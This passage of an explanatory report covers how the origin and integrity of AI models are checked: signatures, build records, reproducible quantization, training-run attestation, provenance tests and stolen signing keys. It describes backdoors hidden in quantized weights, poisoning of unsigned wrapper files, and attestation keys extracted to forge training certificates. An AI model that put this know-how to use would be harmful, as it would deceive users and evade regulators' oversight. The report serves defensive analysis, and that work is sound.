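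Signing identifies a model's publisher, and a company can also use it to control which models run. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (Koch, 2026) describes admission software that checks signatures before it lets a program start. A company could apply the same rule to models, using its own list of approved signers.

### Build records and bills of materials

A signed manifest shows who released a model, but not how they made it. Two systems from the software industry, in-toto and SLSA, add records of the process.

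An in-toto statement is a signed claim about one step. A company that fine-tunes models (trains them further on new data) might sign a statement that it took the model with digest A, trained it on the dataset with digest B, and produced the model with digest C. If every company in the chain signs such a statement, a user can use the digests to trace the finished model back to the original.

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) defines what a build record should contain. According to Koch, this includes the product, the system that built it, the settings and the other components that went into it. The levels describe how hard the record is to falsify. At the first level, a record only has to exist. At the second, a hosted build service signs it. At the third, the service must also keep its signing key out of reach of the build it is running, so that a developer can't use the build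 to forge the record.

A bill of materials lists a product's contents. The two main formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, now have versions for AI that can list a model's datasets, software and configuration. If a dataset turns out to contain poisoned records, a company can search its bills of materials for models that used the dataset, but it will miss any model whose developer didn't list it.

All these records are declarations. Kainan and Hershman (2026) point out in *Agentic process evidence* that a valid signature shows who produced a statement and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the statement is true or complete. They work for JFrog, which sells tools for managing software releases, and they propose a new kind of record. But their point about signatures doesn't depend on that proposal, because a key can sign false statements too. Koch mentions one tool that labels each entry in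 an AI bill of materials as declared, inferred or unresolved, so readers can at least see which entries somebody merely typed in.

A user who doesn't want to rely on declarations can try to repeat the step and compare the results. This works well for ordinary software. Liu and Tsai note that in continuous tests of Debian, a free operating system, more than 96 per cent of the packages in one version were identical when rebuilt. Training a large model again would usually cost far too much, but repeating a cheaper step, such as compression, is more realistic.

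### Why a signature doesn't cover a compressed copy

Many people who run models on their own computers use a quantized copy of the weights the developer released. Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits, for example about four instead of 16. A third party often makes the copy. Its digest differs from the original's, so the developer's signature doesn't cover it.

The third party could sign its quantized copy, but the signature would show only who made the copy. A dishonest third party could insert a back door and still produce a valid signature. To confirm that the copy came from the signed original, somebody has to quantize the original again in the same way and get exactly the same file.

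Liu and Tsai tested whether outsiders have enough information to do this. In August 2026 they took the 200 most-downloaded repositories of GGUF files, a common format for quantized models, from the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Two had no weights, which left 198 repositories from 61 publishers. For each repository, they examined the header of one file and the model card, the publisher's description of the model.

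None of the 198 repositories recorded the full environment in which the publisher made the copy, such as the compiler (the program that turns source code into software) and the type of processor. The GGUF file format has no field for this. Nineteen model cards named the version of the quantization software. The original weights and any calibration data were available for 148 of the repositories, or 111 if the repository itself had to contain a full-precision version.

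The environment can change the weights because of rounding. Quantization software repeatedly multiplies two numbers and adds a third. Some builds round once, at the end, while others also round after the multiplication. If a computer kept only two digits and rounded once, 1.2 × 1.2 + 0.42 would come to 1.86, which rounds to 1.9. If it also rounded the product, 1.44, to 1.4 before adding, the total would be 1.82, which rounds to 1.8. Small differences like this can lead the software to choose a different scale for a whole block of weights.

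The result of zero out of 198 measures what publishers disclose, and many of the files can be reproduced. Liu and Tsai tried to rebuild eight files from four of the repositories. They matched one using only what the cards disclosed. When they added the publisher's exact recipe, which gives the precision of each part of the model, and tried different compiler settings, they matched seven on x86 processors, the type in most PCs, and five on Arm processors. They couldn't reproduce the remaining file, which came from an older version of the software, with any of the six builds they tried.

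Switching off the combined rounding made quantized copies of a test model identical on both kinds of processor. A standard measure of prediction error rose by 0.06 per cent, too little to distinguish from chance. Publishers could therefore fix much of the problem by using this setting and recording a few more details. All the successful rebuilds were of one publisher's files, so it isn't clear how many of the other repositories would be as easy to rebuild.

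Calibration data are harder to deal with. Many quantizers first run the model on sample text to find which weights matter most. When Liu and Tsai repeated this with the same text and software version, none of the 186 sets of results matched the publisher's exactly. The typical difference was about 0.005 per cent, but using the new results changed 141 of the model's 335 blocks of weights. An outsider therefore needs the publisher's own calibration file, and a signed record should include its digest.

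Exact matching matters because an attacker can hide changes among the ordinary differences between builds. In tests on a model with 1.5 billion weights, random tampering with up to about 0.2 per cent of them, or 3 million, could pass as ordinary variation. The statistical test did not detect a targeted change. Even a rebuilt copy that matches exactly can be harmful, because an attacker can prepare original weights that produce harmless output until somebody honestly quantizes them.

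A draft submitted to the IETF proposes recording digests of the original weights, the quantized copy and the quantization software, along with the errors permitted in each layer. This would document which files belong together. But according to Liu and Tsai, someone with another kind of computer couldn't use the software's digest to build an equivalent version, and a small targeted change could stay within the permitted errors.

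### Files outside the signature

A model's behaviour also depends on files other than its weights. Most applications use a wrapper, a program that prepares the user's question for the model and formats the answer. The wrapper reads settings from a configuration file. If the developer signs only the weights, anyone who redistributes the model can change the other files without invalidating the signature.

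Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026), in *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, tested this with harmless changes, such as adding a banner to the model's answers. They altered only the wrapper and its settings, not the weights. Across five main models, the change appeared in 91 to 100 per cent of cases with no defence, and in 75 to 82 per cent when a signature covered the weights but not the altered files.

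The partial signature probably didn't cause that drop, since it didn't cover the files that changed. Arif and colleagues attribute rates below 100 per cent to how programs displayed, read and filtered the answers. They also say that signing the complete release would block the attack. The altered files would then no longer match the manifest. This defence works only if users insist on the original developer's signature, because the attacker could sign the altered release under another name.

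The manifest in the hospital example would cover a wrapper that came in the same folder as the weights. It wouldn't cover one that the hospital got from another supplier or wrote itself, so the hospital would need a separate signature or record for it.

### The cost of checking a large model

Checking a signature on a short manifest takes almost no time, but hashing the weights requires reading every byte. Gan and Ghodsi found that a processor took up to 26 seconds to hash GPT2-XL, a 2019 model with 1.6 billion weights, depending on the hash function. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (Spoczynski and Melara, 2025) reports that checking a 100 GB model with SHA-256 can take several minutes. The two figures are roughly consistent. If each GPT2-XL weight takes up four bytes, the slowest hash function processed about 0.25 GB a second, and 100 GB would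 take just under seven minutes at that rate.

A few minutes matter little if the hospital checks the model once, since downloading 100 GB over a one-gigabit connection already takes more than 13 minutes. But somebody could alter the files on the hospital's disk after the check. Gan and Ghodsi point to an intern who sabotaged models inside ByteDance, TikTok's owner, and argue that users should ideally check a model every time they load it. A cloud company that starts hundreds of copies a day would then notice the delay.

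Gan and Ghodsi's system, Sentry, moves the hashing to the GPU. It splits the weights into blocks, hashes thousands of blocks at once and combines the digests in a Merkle tree. With the hash function SHA-3, this was up to 269 times faster than hashing on the CPU. With SHA-256, it was only 1.1 to 30 times faster, because modern CPUs have dedicated circuits for that function. The tree's root also differs from an ordinary hash of the file, so users benefit only if the developer signs the root.

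Spoczynski and Melara, who work for Intel, propose a similar system and want to combine it with attestation by Intel's processors. They argue that signing fits AI poorly because people keep modifying models, and each new version needs new digests and a new signature. A tree helps here too, because if fine-tuning changes only a few layers, the developer can reuse the digests of the others. Spoczynski and Melara also worry that models with dozens of contributors will need dozens of signatures. This seems a smaller problem, since several people can sign the same digest and checking each signature takes a fraction of a second.

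### Certificates from the training run

Instead of trusting a developer's account of how it made a model, a user could ask the machine that trained it. Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL\*M*, built a system that does this with parts already on sale: an Intel processor that can isolate a virtual machine from its operator, and an Nvidia H100 in confidential mode. To certify a training run, PAL\*M works as follows:

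1. An auditor asks for a training run and sends a nonce.
2. The program in the virtual machine reads the training data, settings, model design and tokenizer into protected memory and hashes them.
3. It trains the model on the GPU and hashes the finished weights.
4. The processor signs a report with the digests, the nonce, the type of operation and a measurement of the virtual machine. The GPU's own attestation goes with it.
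5. The auditor checks the signatures, compares the virtual machine and the GPU with reference values from their suppliers, and compares the digests with those of the data and model in question.

The signed result connects a particular model to particular data and code without revealing either the data or the weights.

Large datasets complicate the second step because they may not fit in protected memory. The program then has to read records from an ordinary disk during training, and the machine's operator could swap records after an initial check. PAL\*M therefore hashes each record as it reads it. But training programs read records in random order, and an ordinary running hash would give a different result for each order.

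The solution is a multiset hash, which turns each record into a number, multiplies the numbers, and keeps the remainder after division by a large prime. Suppose three records have the numbers 3, 5 and 7, and the prime is 11. Their product is 105, which leaves a remainder of 6 regardless of the order in which the program reads the records. If the operator replaces the second record with one whose number is 4, the product is 84 and the remainder is 7. The real prime has 2,048 bits, so that nobody can find a set of false records with the right remainder. The program also attaches each record's position before hashing it, which exposes an operator who supplies record 9 when the program requested record 4.

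Chantasantitam and colleagues applied the same method to fine-tuning, quantization, tests and chats. The table shows how long each operation took with and without PAL\*M. The program read any datasets from disk. "Llama" here means Llama-3.1-8B, which has 8 billion weights.

| Operation | Without PAL\*M | With PAL\*M | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training GPT-2 (124 million weights) | 401 min | 425 min | 6% |
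| Fine-tuning Llama | 258 min | 262 min | 1% |
| Quantizing Llama | 774 s | 813 s | 5% |
| Testing Llama on a multiple-choice exam | 7.8 min | 8.8 min | 13% |
| A chat of 50 prompts with Llama | 227 s | 256 s | 13% |
| A single answer from Llama | 15 s | 43 s | 198% |
| Calculating statistics about a dataset | 332 min | 577 min | 74% |

These increases are larger than the paper's own percentages because the paper divides the extra time by the total time with PAL\*M. Its summary puts the overhead for common operations below 11 per cent, but its tables show 11.4 per cent for the chat, even when calculated this way. None of the figures includes the overhead of confidential computing itself, because the comparison runs also used the protected virtual machine.

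The single answer is slow because PAL\*M has to hash Llama's 15 GB of weights, which takes about 27 seconds whether the user asks one question or fifty. Dataset statistics are slow because multiplying such large numbers takes longer than the simple calculation on each record. When a dataset fits in protected memory, the program can hash it once in the ordinary way, and the training overhead falls to about 0.01 per cent.

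### What the certificate assumes

As usual in confidential computing, the auditor has to trust both chipmakers, and the prototype sends the GPU's evidence to Nvidia's own verifier. Chantasantitam and colleagues leave physical attacks out of their analysis, although the likely attacker may own the machine, as with chip licensing. They also leave out side channels, which leak secrets through things like timing. A software tool confirmed that, under these assumptions, nobody could forge or replay a certificate, but it didn't test the hardware.

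Someone also has to read the training program, since attestation only identifies it. If the program contained a hidden instruction to add extra data, its certificate would still pass verification.

The largest gap is scale. Chantasantitam and colleagues trained only GPT-2, on one H100 GPU, and left training across many machines for later work. The run took about 24,000 seconds, so even at roughly the H100's maximum of 10^15 operations per second, it would have used 2.4 × 10^19 operations. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report models that took more than 10^26 operations to train, about four million times as many.

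### What could a regulator learn?

PAL\*M may be most useful to a regulator because its certificates can be chained. A test certificate shows that the model with digest C got a certain score on a certain exam, and a chat certificate shows that the model with digest C produced a certain answer. A regulator with both could confirm, without seeing the weights, that the developer used the tested model in that chat rather than swapping in a different one.

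A training certificate could likewise show that a model was trained on an inspected dataset. The dataset's digest alone doesn't reveal its contents, so the regulator would need a trusted body to examine the data and publish the digest. Another option is to run an approved program over the data inside the protected machine and certify only the resulting statistics.

A workload certificate is a broader kind of signed, hardware-backed statement, covering what a group of chips computed. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that these certificates could cover the amount of computing power used, the data and training methods, and whether a developer had deployed a model. A government could then check whether a developer had crossed a reporting threshold, such as 10^26 operations, without relying on the developer's word. PAL\*M certifies inputs and outputs but doesn't count operations. Counting them would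 require tamper-resistant counters, which AI chips still lack.

O'Gara and colleagues say leading developers often use more than 100,000 H100s, and a developer could also leave some of them out when adding up the operations of a large training run. They suggest encrypting the links between chips, which could help verify which chips worked together. Current attestation can't verify this.

As with a hidden cluster, certificates don't help if a developer trains a second model without certifying it. A developer could also start from uncertified weights and certify only the fine-tuning. The certificate would give the digest of the starting model, but the regulator still wouldn't know where that model came from.

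## Can a model's ancestry be established if its maker does not certify it?

If a developer certifies nothing, or starts from weights that nobody certified, a regulator has to examine the model itself to work out where it came from. This is common. Hugging Face had about 2.9 million model repositories in July 2026, and its field for naming a model's parent is optional and unverified. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) cites a count in which more than 60 per cent of models on the site named no parent.

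An authority that restricts a model because of its origin would also have to deal with its descendants. These include fine-tuned and quantized versions, merges (which combine the weights of several models) and distilled models (which developers train on another model's answers). To identify a parent, an examiner can compare the models' weights or outputs, or look for a mark that the parent's developer planted before release.

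### Comparing weights

A model trained from scratch starts with random weights. Fine-tuning usually changes weights only slightly, so a fine-tuned model stays close to its parent. The examiner has to decide how close is too close for coincidence. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, do this by using the fact that the units (artificial neurons) in a layer have no natural order. In its simplest form, the test works like this:

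1. The examiner compares the suspect's weights with the candidate parent's, unit by unit, and records how similar they are.
2. The examiner shuffles the candidate's units at random, say 999 times, and records the similarity each time.
3. If the models are unrelated, the original order has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of giving the best match. If it does give the best match, the models are probably related.

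Zhu and colleagues tested 21 models with the architecture of Meta's Llama 2 and identified all 69 related pairs among the 210 possible pairs. One of the models had been trained further on 750 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), more than a third of the number used to train Llama 2.

A copier could defeat this test by shuffling the units, which doesn't change the model's answers. Zhu and colleagues therefore designed another test that first matches each unit with its closest counterpart. For the 141 unrelated pairs, its results were spread roughly evenly between 0 and 1, so a cut-off of 0.01 should wrongly flag about 1 per cent of unrelated pairs, though the sample is too small to confirm such a low rate. The results were close to zero for every related pair they tried, even when they had retrained whole layers.

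Bin Adil and Aamir's tool makes this kind of comparison in about two minutes for a model with 7 billion weights, reading 100 to 300 MB of the model instead of the full 15 GB. In a test of 15 models against eight candidate parents each, it found all 13 true matches and raised no false alarms in the other 107 comparisons. That result is still compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 2.8 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

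The tool can also link a quantized copy to its parent when nobody can rebuild the copy exactly. A four-bit copy of Mistral 7B scored 0.998 for similarity to the original and 0.003 for similarity to an unrelated model of the same shape. A high score doesn't show that a copy is safe, because a back door that altered only a few weights would hardly change the score. The tool also estimates how much each parent contributed to a merged model. In one merge with a published recipe, its estimates were within 0.011 of the true proportions.

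Comparing weights doesn't detect distillation, because the new model can start from its own random weights and learn only from the other model's answers. Zhu and colleagues count distilled models as independent, and *Training Leaves Traces* (2026), which compares seven methods on small models of known ancestry, counts them as unrelated. A method can therefore score perfectly in either study without being able to detect distillation.

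### Comparing outputs

Many developers offer a model only through an online service and keep its weights private. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) test a model's ancestry using only the models' outputs. They give a suspect model and a candidate parent the same random prompts and count how often the two predict the same next token. They then compare the suspect with unrelated control models in the same way. If the suspect agrees with the candidate significantly more often than with any control, they conclude that it is descended from the candidate.

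Suppose a suspect agrees with the candidate on 1,500 of 3,000 prompts and with the closest control on 1,200. The gap is 10 percentage points, with a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5/3,000 + 0.4 × 0.6/3,000), or about 1.3 points, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. With only 100 prompts, the standard error would be 7 points and the same gap would be weak evidence.

Nikolić and colleagues tried this on two collections from Hugging Face, with 100 and 383 derived models. Using 3,000 prompts, they identified 80 to 90 per cent of the derived models, and 90 to 95 per cent of their identifications were correct. When they used more prompts, they found more descendants but also wrongly matched more models that were similar for other reasons. For example, two medical models trained on similar data may give similar answers although neither was derived from the other.

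The results also depend heavily on the controls. With only four controls chosen at random, fewer than 10 per cent of identifications in the larger, more varied collection were correct. Nikolić and colleagues didn't test the method against developers who deliberately disguise a model's outputs.

In later work, *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) handles models with several ancestors by producing a list of likely ones. Its tests used 455 models, none with more than 3 billion weights. When a suspect had two true ancestors among 50 candidates, the list included both in 96 per cent of cases and contained 2.1 names on average. Qiu and colleagues see such tools as a way to screen models before experts check them. That seems right given results such as those in *TokenPrint* (2026), which compared models by their outputs and scored a related pair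 higher than an unrelated pair only about 86 per cent of the time.

### Planted marks

A developer who expects copying can train a model to give odd replies to secret questions. *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* (2025) describes an earlier scheme in which eight questions share one answer, all of them random strings. The owner claims a suspect model if it gives that answer to at least one of the questions, which an unrelated model would almost never do by chance. Another scheme uses up to 1,024 ordinary questions with unusual answers, such as "Deutsch" for the official language of Germany. An unrelated model might occasionally give one of these answers, so the owner would need several matches.

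Changes to the model can weaken a mark. In *Language Model Fingerprinting Requires Rethinking Watermark Teachers* (2026), one mark had a detection score of about 100 when only the model's instructions changed. The score was below 50 after pruning, which removes some of the weights, and about 11 after fine-tuning.

Marks in a model's text can also reveal whether another model was distilled from it. The developer uses a secret key to divide the vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens, then nudges the model towards green ones. If half the vocabulary is green, 1,000 tokens of unmarked text should contain about 500 green tokens, with a standard deviation of about 16 if the tokens are independent. A count of 600 would be more than six standard deviations above that. *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (2026) describes a way to choose the green tokens so that a model trained on the marked text is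 likely to pick up the same bias, and reports that owners can reliably detect distillation with it.

*Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a method for detecting distillation in models that handle both images and text, without relying on a planted mark. The method compares how confidently each possible teacher and a set of reference models predict the suspect model's answers. The examiner needs questions similar to those used in the distillation, which an outsider may not know.

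Planted marks are most useful to developers protecting their own models. A government that wanted to restrict a foreign developer's models would need that developer to plant the marks and hand over the secrets needed to detect them. An owner who reveals the secret questions in a public dispute makes it easier for later copiers to train their models to stop giving the marked replies.

### How many innocent models would a test flag?

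Suppose an authority checks 1,000 models, of which 20 derive from a restricted model. Its test catches 99 per cent of derived models and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest:

- derived models flagged: 20 × 0.99 = 19.8
- innocent models flagged: 980 × 0.01 = 9.8

The test classifies 99 per cent of models correctly, but about 10 of the roughly 30 models it flags are false positives. A developer whose model is flagged therefore has about a one in three chance of being innocent.

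If 500 of the 1,000 models were derived, the same test would flag 500, only five of them wrongly. Nikolić and colleagues' figure of 90 to 95 per cent correct identifications may therefore not hold in a general search, since 383 of the 531 models in their larger collection were derived. If 2 per cent of the 2.9 million Hugging Face repositories were derived, an authority that used the 99 per cent test on all of them would wrongly flag about 28,000.

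A second test whose errors were independent of the first test's would probably clear all ten innocent models. But if similar training data can produce a false match in both tests, both could easily implicate the same innocent developer. Records of the training run would be a better check. Bin Adil and Aamir consider a false accusation worse than a missed descendant, so their tool gives an inconclusive verdict when it estimates the probability of descent at between 50 and 90 per cent.

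### Did Huawei's Pangu come from Qwen?

In July 2025 a group called HonestAGI accused Huawei of building its Pangu Pro MoE model from Qwen2.5-14B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. The group's paper, *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025), examined four sets of weights in each layer's attention mechanism, which relates the words in a text to one another. For each set, the group calculated the standard deviation of the weights in every layer and compared how it rose and fell through the two models. The correlations ranged from 0.867 to 0.973 and averaged 0.927. Most pairs among the twelve models the group compared scored between 0.3 and 0.7.

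The accusers also pointed to Alibaba copyright notices in Huawei's published code (zhangxinyue, 2025). Huawei's research lab replied that it had not built the model by further training another company's model, according to The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025). Yicai's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM* reports that the lab also said it had followed the relevant standards when referencing other open-source code. That could explain the notices, since a company can reuse code without reusing weights.

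The correlation is suspicious but not conclusive. Some pairs within Alibaba's own Qwen family reached about 0.9, so 0.927 is less exceptional than the comparison with unrelated models suggests. *Who Built This Model?* (Chen, Shang and Liu, 2026) later tested several measures, including HonestAGI's, on more than 110 pairs of models. HonestAGI's measure correctly gave high scores to models with a common base, but the scores of independently trained models overlapped with those of different-sized models from the same series, even around 0.92. The paper rescaled its scores, so its 0.92 may not be equivalent to 0.92 on HonestAGI's scale, but the overlap is a reason not to treat one high score as proof.

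HonestAGI's analysis later disappeared from GitHub, though The Decoder found an archived copy. Bin Adil and Aamir say that no neutral party could repeat the calculations.

### South Korea's "from scratch" rule

To receive public support through South Korea's national foundation-model project, teams must develop their models from scratch. This rule led to two disputes in January 2026.

On 1 January the head of another start-up claimed that Upstage's Solar Open 100B came from GLM-4.5-Air, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. According to Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled*, he had found a 96.8 per cent similarity between parts of the two models' LayerNorm weights, which rescale signals inside a model. Upstage held a public session the next day and disclosed its full training record. Its chief executive called the similarity a statistical illusion, Asia Business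 Daily reports.

This illusion arises easily because LayerNorm weights usually start at 1 and tend to stay positive. For example, the short lists of weights (1.0, 1.1, 0.9) and (1.1, 0.9, 1.0) have a correlation of −0.5, but their cosine similarity, a common measure of whether two lists point in the same direction, is 0.99. *solar vs glm*, an analysis of the two models, concluded that LayerNorm weights alone are not enough to determine whether one model derives from another. *South Korea's AI-model plagiarism spat ends fast, leaving hard questions* (Yoo, 2026) reports that the dispute ended with a public apology and technical verification.

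In the other dispute, the accusation was true. Naver Cloud acknowledged that its model used the vision encoder, which processes images, from Alibaba's Qwen, according to Digital Today's *Naver Cloud not reviewing second bid for national AI project*. Naver had passed the performance tests, but on 15 January the Ministry of Science and ICT eliminated it for lack of originality. Asia Business Daily says Naver used the encoder's weights unmodified, while Digital Today's *Government to add one elite team in homegrown foundation model project* says it fine-tuned them. Neither approach would have met the rule that a team using open-source material must show it reinitialised the weights and retrained them on its own data.

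Asia Business Daily's *Fate Determined by Originality Criteria* (2026) reports that the ministry made the decision and allowed ten days for objections before the results became final. It also reports that Naver argued it had its own encoder, but the ministry did not consider this because the explanation arrived after the evaluation had begun. Naver said it respected the decision and was not considering a second attempt.

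The rule puts the burden of proof on the developer, so the ministry didn't have to rely on a statistical test. This works when teams want public money and can be asked for their training records in return. Getting those records from a foreign developer who wanted nothing from the authority would be much harder. A company enforcing its model's licence faces a similar problem if it suspects that a start-up fine-tuned the company's model and claimed to have trained it from scratch. The company would ordinarily have to persuade a court, and might have only the start-up's outputs as evidence.

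A rule about origin also has to define how much inheritance counts. Naver lost its place because of one component. A different rule might allow a borrowed encoder but ban a merge that took a tenth of its weights from a restricted model. Distillation is even harder to judge, because a distilled model can start from random weights and so meet the first half of the Korean test, but it meets the second half only if another model's answers count as the developer's own data.

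## What happens when an authority's keys are stolen?

The damage from a stolen signing key depends largely on how soon somebody notices and whether anyone can replace the key. The table compares four cases in which companies lost control of keys that other people relied on.

| Case | What the company lost | Who noticed | How long it took | Could trust be restored? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DigiNotar, 2011 | Control of keys that sign website certificates | Its staff, then a Gmail user in Iran | 9 days for the staff, 49 for the public | Yes for the web, within days; DigiNotar went bankrupt |
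| Nvidia, 2022 | Two code-signing certificates with their private keys | The thieves announced it | Days | Partly, because Windows still had to accept old drivers |
| MSI, 2023 | Keys that sign PC firmware | The thieves announced it | About a month from the announcement to the leak | Not on PCs with the key's digest fused in |
| PKfail, 2024 | A test key that many PC makers had shipped by mistake | A security company | About 19 months after the key leaked | Yes, one PC at a time |

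### DigiNotar

DigiNotar was a Dutch certificate authority that vouched for websites and parts of the Dutch government. Browsers worldwide accepted its certificates. *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012) reconstructed the break-in for the Dutch interior ministry. An intruder entered DigiNotar's web servers on 17 June 2011, reached the network with the certificate servers on 1 July and issued the first false certificate on 10 July. The investigators identified 531 false certificates and warned that their list was incomplete.

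One of these certificates covered Google's sites, including Gmail. Somebody used it for weeks to pose as Google and probably to read users' traffic. Computers at 298,140 internet addresses checked with DigiNotar whether the certificate was valid, and 95 per cent of those addresses were in Iran. The number of people affected is much less certain, since many users can share an address.

DigiNotar kept its keys in a highly secured room, in a hardware security module, a device that signs with a key without releasing it. According to ENISA's *Operation Black Tulip*, an independent auditor checked the company every year. But the intruder could use the keys without copying them by taking over the servers that could request signatures from the module. Staff activated keys with smartcards, and some servers issued revocation lists automatically, so the keys on those servers must have been active. Petrie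 recommends secure hardware for the keys that sign chip licences too. It would stop a thief from taking the key, but an intruder who controlled the computer that uses it could still sign licences.

The staff discovered the false certificates on 19 July, after repairing an automatic test that compared issued certificates with the company's records. They revoked the ones they found and hired a security firm. On 28 July they learned that somebody in Iran had checked a false certificate. By then they thought they had contained the break-in, but they had missed the Google certificate.

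The public found out on 28 August, when a Gmail user in Iran posted a warning he had received from Chrome. Chrome applied an extra check to Google's own certificates that other browsers might not have applied. By 3 September, the Dutch government and most browser makers had stopped trusting DigiNotar, and on 20 September a court declared it bankrupt. Its owner, VASCO, had claimed the breach would have little material impact on DigiNotar's business, according to IEEE Spectrum's *DigiNotar Certificate Authority Breach Crashes e-Government in the Netherlands*.

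Browser makers had to reject all of DigiNotar's certificates because nobody could tell which ones were false. The intruder had tampered with the logs, which DigiNotar kept on the same servers. The intruder could also have given a false certificate the same serial number as a real one, and revocation lists identify certificates by serial number. As a stopgap, the investigators had DigiNotar's online checking service approve only the serial numbers of known certificates. This blocked false certificates with unknown serial numbers but not any that reused a known one.

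DigiNotar's certificates were harder to revoke because honest customers relied on them. Its government certificates were not revoked until 28 September, more than three weeks after the government publicly withdrew its trust. The Dutch tax administration kept using some DigiNotar certificates even after most others had gone in November, adding security measures and accepting the remaining risk. A chip authority would face the same pressure to delay revocation if hospitals and banks depended on chips certified with a suspect key.

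### Nvidia's code-signing certificates

In February 2022 an extortion group called Lapsus$ broke into Nvidia. Among other things, it demanded that Nvidia remove the cryptocurrency mining limit from its gaming cards. The group then published stolen files, including two of Nvidia's driver-signing certificates and their private keys. By early March, security researchers had found hacking tools and remote-control malware signed with the stolen certificates.

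Both certificates had expired, one in 2014 and the other in 2018. Windows still loaded drivers signed with them because it made an exception for older drivers to keep old hardware working. Blocking the certificates completely would also have blocked genuine Nvidia drivers. Microsoft instead pointed administrators to settings that control which Nvidia drivers a computer may load, but these settings protected only the organisations that used them.

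There is no public evidence that Lapsus$ got the keys that sign GPU firmware or certify GPUs' identities. The group demanded that Nvidia remove the mining limit, which suggests that it didn't have the firmware keys, since with them it could have tried to remove the limit itself. Stolen firmware keys would matter much more to a chip authority than stolen driver certificates, because the thief could sign firmware that has no licence check.

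### MSI and PKfail

In April 2023 a ransomware group called Money Message claimed to have stolen about 1.5 terabytes of data from MSI, a Taiwanese PC maker, and it published files about a month later. Binarly, a firmware security company, found in those files the keys that signed firmware for 57 MSI products and keys for Intel's Boot Guard on 116 products.

Boot Guard makes an Intel processor check the firmware's signature before running it. The PC maker permanently fuses a digest of its public key into the hardware, so nobody can replace the key, even after the matching private key leaks. The PCs affected by MSI's leak will therefore always accept firmware signed with the leaked key and reject firmware signed with a new one. MSI told customers to download firmware only from its website. This helps owners who want genuine firmware, but it doesn't stop an owner from installing something else.

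In the PKfail case, PC makers shipped unsafe keys themselves. American Megatrends, which supplies firmware to PC makers, included test keys in its sample code with labels such as "DO NOT TRUST". It expected the makers to replace them, but many didn't. The keys were at the top of the key hierarchy in Secure Boot, the system that should let a PC start only approved software. In December 2022, somebody posted the private half of one test key on GitHub, protected by a four-character password. Binarly announced the problem in July 2024, after finding test keys in hundreds of device models, the earliest from 2012.

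PKfail affected more models than the MSI leak, but it was easier to repair because PCs store this key in rewritable memory. Each maker had to release an update and each owner had to install it, so some PCs will probably keep the test key for as long as they are in use. An authority that certified chips would have to check which public keys the factory had installed, since everyone in the supply chain may assume that somebody else has replaced a test key.

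### When the thief owns the machine

A machine's owner can also extract a key from it. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) summarise an attack they disclosed in October 2025. With physical access and equipment costing under $1,000, they extracted an attestation key from an Intel server processor that had all its security updates. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000.

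The stolen key let the attackers sign any report for Intel's trusted execution environments. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a forum post by an employee of the blockchain company Ritual, says the attack took about 15 minutes and a report with nonsensical measurements passed at Intel's highest trust level.

The result for AMD was narrower. Chuang and colleagues took signing keys from a program running inside a protected virtual machine on one of AMD's latest server processors. This breaks the secrecy the virtual machine is meant to provide, but it isn't the same as forging AMD's own attestation, which other researchers did in 2026.

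Chuang and colleagues also undermined Nvidia's GPU attestation without taking any key from a GPU. A customer relies on the main processor to show that the protected virtual machine is real and that the attested GPU belongs to it. Once the researchers could forge the processor's report, they could present the attestation of a GPU in another computer as their own. They passed Nvidia's check while running AI workloads with no protection. In the hospital example, the hospital would see both the processor and the GPU pass while the operator read its patients' records.

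An authority that only wanted to identify chip 4471 would lose less, because the GPU's report would still come from a genuine Nvidia chip. But the authority would no longer know which computer the chip was in or what that computer was running. Certificates for training runs would be affected most. In PAL\*M, an Intel processor signs the certificate, so a developer with a key extracted from such a processor could certify a run that never took place. Chantasantitam and colleagues could leave such attacks out of their analysis because they were studying a prototype, but a regulator checking a reluctant developer would have to account for them.

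### Why the chipmakers call this out of scope

Intel and AMD replied on the day of the disclosure. In *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel maintained its position that physical attacks of this type are out of scope. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD gave the same reason for planning no mitigations. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel also indicated that it couldn't fix the underlying weakness in current processors with a microcode update (a change to a processor's low-level instructions).

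In a statement on two related attacks, Intel declined to issue a CVE, the standard public identifier for a security flaw. It advised relying parties to understand how the machines they trust are physically protected.

For many cloud customers, this is workable advice. A hospital that rents from a large cloud company mostly worries about hackers, other customers and dishonest administrators working from a keyboard. An attacker who needs to touch the server has to get past guards and identity checks, and the cloud company would lose business if customers found out its staff had helped. A technician could still attack the server, or somebody could tamper with it during delivery, and KU Leuven (2025) warns that one of the earlier attacks could leave no trace. But the hospital can at least choose a provider it trusts.

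An export authority can't choose who holds a smuggled chip. Its likely attacker owns the machine, keeps it in a private building and can spend months on the attack. The owner can also ruin a few processors while practising, which would be expensive but perhaps worthwhile for somebody with thousands of chips to hide. Intel's and AMD's assurances depend on a trustworthy party guarding the machine, but the authority is trying to find out whether the owner is trustworthy.

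System designers still combine these two assumptions. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026), published nine months after the Intel attack, describes a design that places no trust in the companies providing the machines but assumes that Intel's and Nvidia's protections work correctly. The providers normally have physical access to the machines, so the second assumption requires some of the trust that the design is supposed to avoid.

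### What changed in 2026

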